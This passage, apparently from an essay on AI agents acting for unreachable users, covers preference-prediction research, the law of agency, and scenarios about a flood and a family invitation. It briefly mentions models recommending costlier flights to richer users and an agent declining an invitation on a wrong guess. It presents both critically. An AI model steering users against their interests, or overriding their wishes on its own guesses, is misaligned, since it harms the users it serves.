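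Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, in a typical pair of lives, about a fifth of people really do prefer the less popular one. A model that predicts the majority's preference will be wrong about those people. Giving the model each person's age, sex, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions on topics such as money, work and risk didn't meaningfully improve its predictions. The researchers say they can't establish what specific individuals prefer.

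Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, find the same pattern in four other datasets. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of people's differences from that average. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored better than the models in all four datasets. One of these was the dataset behind *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which reported that its digital twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

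When people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average was stable rather than noise, and nearly all of that stable part was specific to the question. A person might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and no general description of them would reveal it. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

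Ahn and colleagues also report a result that counts against the P4, which relies on further training. In the two cases they could compare, models captured less of what was particular to each person after further training on human answers than before. Those models learned from many people at once, though, and training on one person's writing may work differently.

So population patterns are a reasonable substitute for asking when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with the clot-dissolving drug, but a poor one when preferences differ. An agent that uses them also has to pick a population, and the majority view about who should decide is different among older Koreans than among Americans. When preferences differ, the best substitute for asking someone now is having asked them the same question before.

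### What the law expects of a human agent

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software companies did. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and must stay within the authority the principal has given, put the principal's interests before their own, and pass on what the principal would want to know. Someone who has to put another's interests first is called a fiduciary.

An agent's authority depends on what the principal has said or done, and on what the agent can reasonably take that to mean. Ruth let her agent read her email, but that alone doesn't entitle it to end a friendship on her behalf. *Surrogate Decision Making* gives three requirements for a health-care surrogate: evidence of authorisation, the surrogate's acceptance, and an understanding on both sides that the surrogate will direct the matter. A user who presses "connect Gmail" has given a little evidence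 of authorisation, but has probably never thought about whether the agent will direct the matter.

Under English law, an agent may go beyond its instructions in an emergency if it acts in good faith and for the principal's benefit, but only if it can't ask the principal first. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train and nobody came for it, so the railway put it in a stable. The court made the owner pay the bill. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes, and the railway sold them before they rotted. The railway lost because it could have contacted the owner before selling.

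Some legal scholars have proposed holding AI agents to similar duties. Software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages, so in practice the duties would have to fall on the company that runs it. A duty of loyalty would bar a company from steering Ruth towards restaurants that pay it a commission. It would do less about the models that recommended more expensive flights to rich users, since they had nothing to gain. The duty to follow instructions would protect the users who asked for the cheapest flight, and the duty to inform would require the agent to mention that it had passed over a cheaper one.

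An agent could fulfill all of these duties without knowing what Ruth wants. A perfectly loyal agent that believed she was too busy for her family would decline Dana's invitation and report that it had done so. The law also assumes that the principal can take back control. Traditionally, an ordinary agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which is why people who want someone to act for them after that point sign a special power of attorney. If Ruth were in a coma instead of on a plane, the permission she gave an agent to handle her email would be a weak basis for it to run her life.

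### Four policies for an unreachable user

Suppose Ruth is on a nine-hour flight when her neighbour emails that water is running out from under her kitchen door. He can shut off the supply in the street, and he has found a plumber who can get into the house if Ruth agrees. Ruth once told her agent never to let anyone in without asking her.

Suppose instead that Ruth has no signal until Saturday, and Dana wants an answer by Friday. Last autumn Ruth told the agent to turn down weekends away when work was busy.

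| Policy | The leak | Dana's invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The water runs for nine hours | Dana hears a day late |
| Take a reversible step | The neighbour shuts off the water | Dana learns that Ruth will reply on Saturday |
| Follow the standing instruction | The plumber stays out | Unclear, since the calendar is empty |
| Act on the best guess | The plumber goes in | The agent declines |

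For the leak, the reversible step is clearly best. It stops the damage and keeps strangers out of the house, and Ruth can undo it by turning a tap.

If the tap in the street is stuck, the agent has to choose between Ruth's instruction and its guess. Suppose nine more hours of water would do $8,000 of damage, and there is a 20% chance that Ruth would object to the plumber and would have paid $3,000 to keep him out. Letting him in then costs her $600 on average, plus his bill. The guess is also safe, because nearly everyone wants a flood stopped, and Ruth was probably thinking of delivery drivers when she gave the instruction. The agent should let the plumber in and ask the neighbour to stay with him. If Ruth had written "not even for a leak, there are clients' files in the kitchen, ring my sister", the agent should ring her sister, because an instruction that covers the case takes priority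 over a guess, as an advance directive does.

The agent should be more patient with Dana's invitation. Its best guess rests on two old refusals, and Ruth has since changed her mind. The standing instruction dates from last autumn and may not apply to an empty weekend. If the agent relies on either, it could refuse a third time just to answer Dana one day sooner. Waiting is better, but Dana might take silence as a refusal, so a short holding reply is better still. Cancelling later might not undo an acceptance, because Dana may already have turned someone else away to give Ruth the last bed.

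Even a holding reply uses Ruth's name without her approval, and an agent that must check with her before sending any email can't send one unless she has already allowed such messages and said how much they may reveal. If she is out of reach because of her knee operation, the agent should tell Dana only that Ruth will answer on Saturday, because Ruth may not want her cousin to know about the operation before her sister does.
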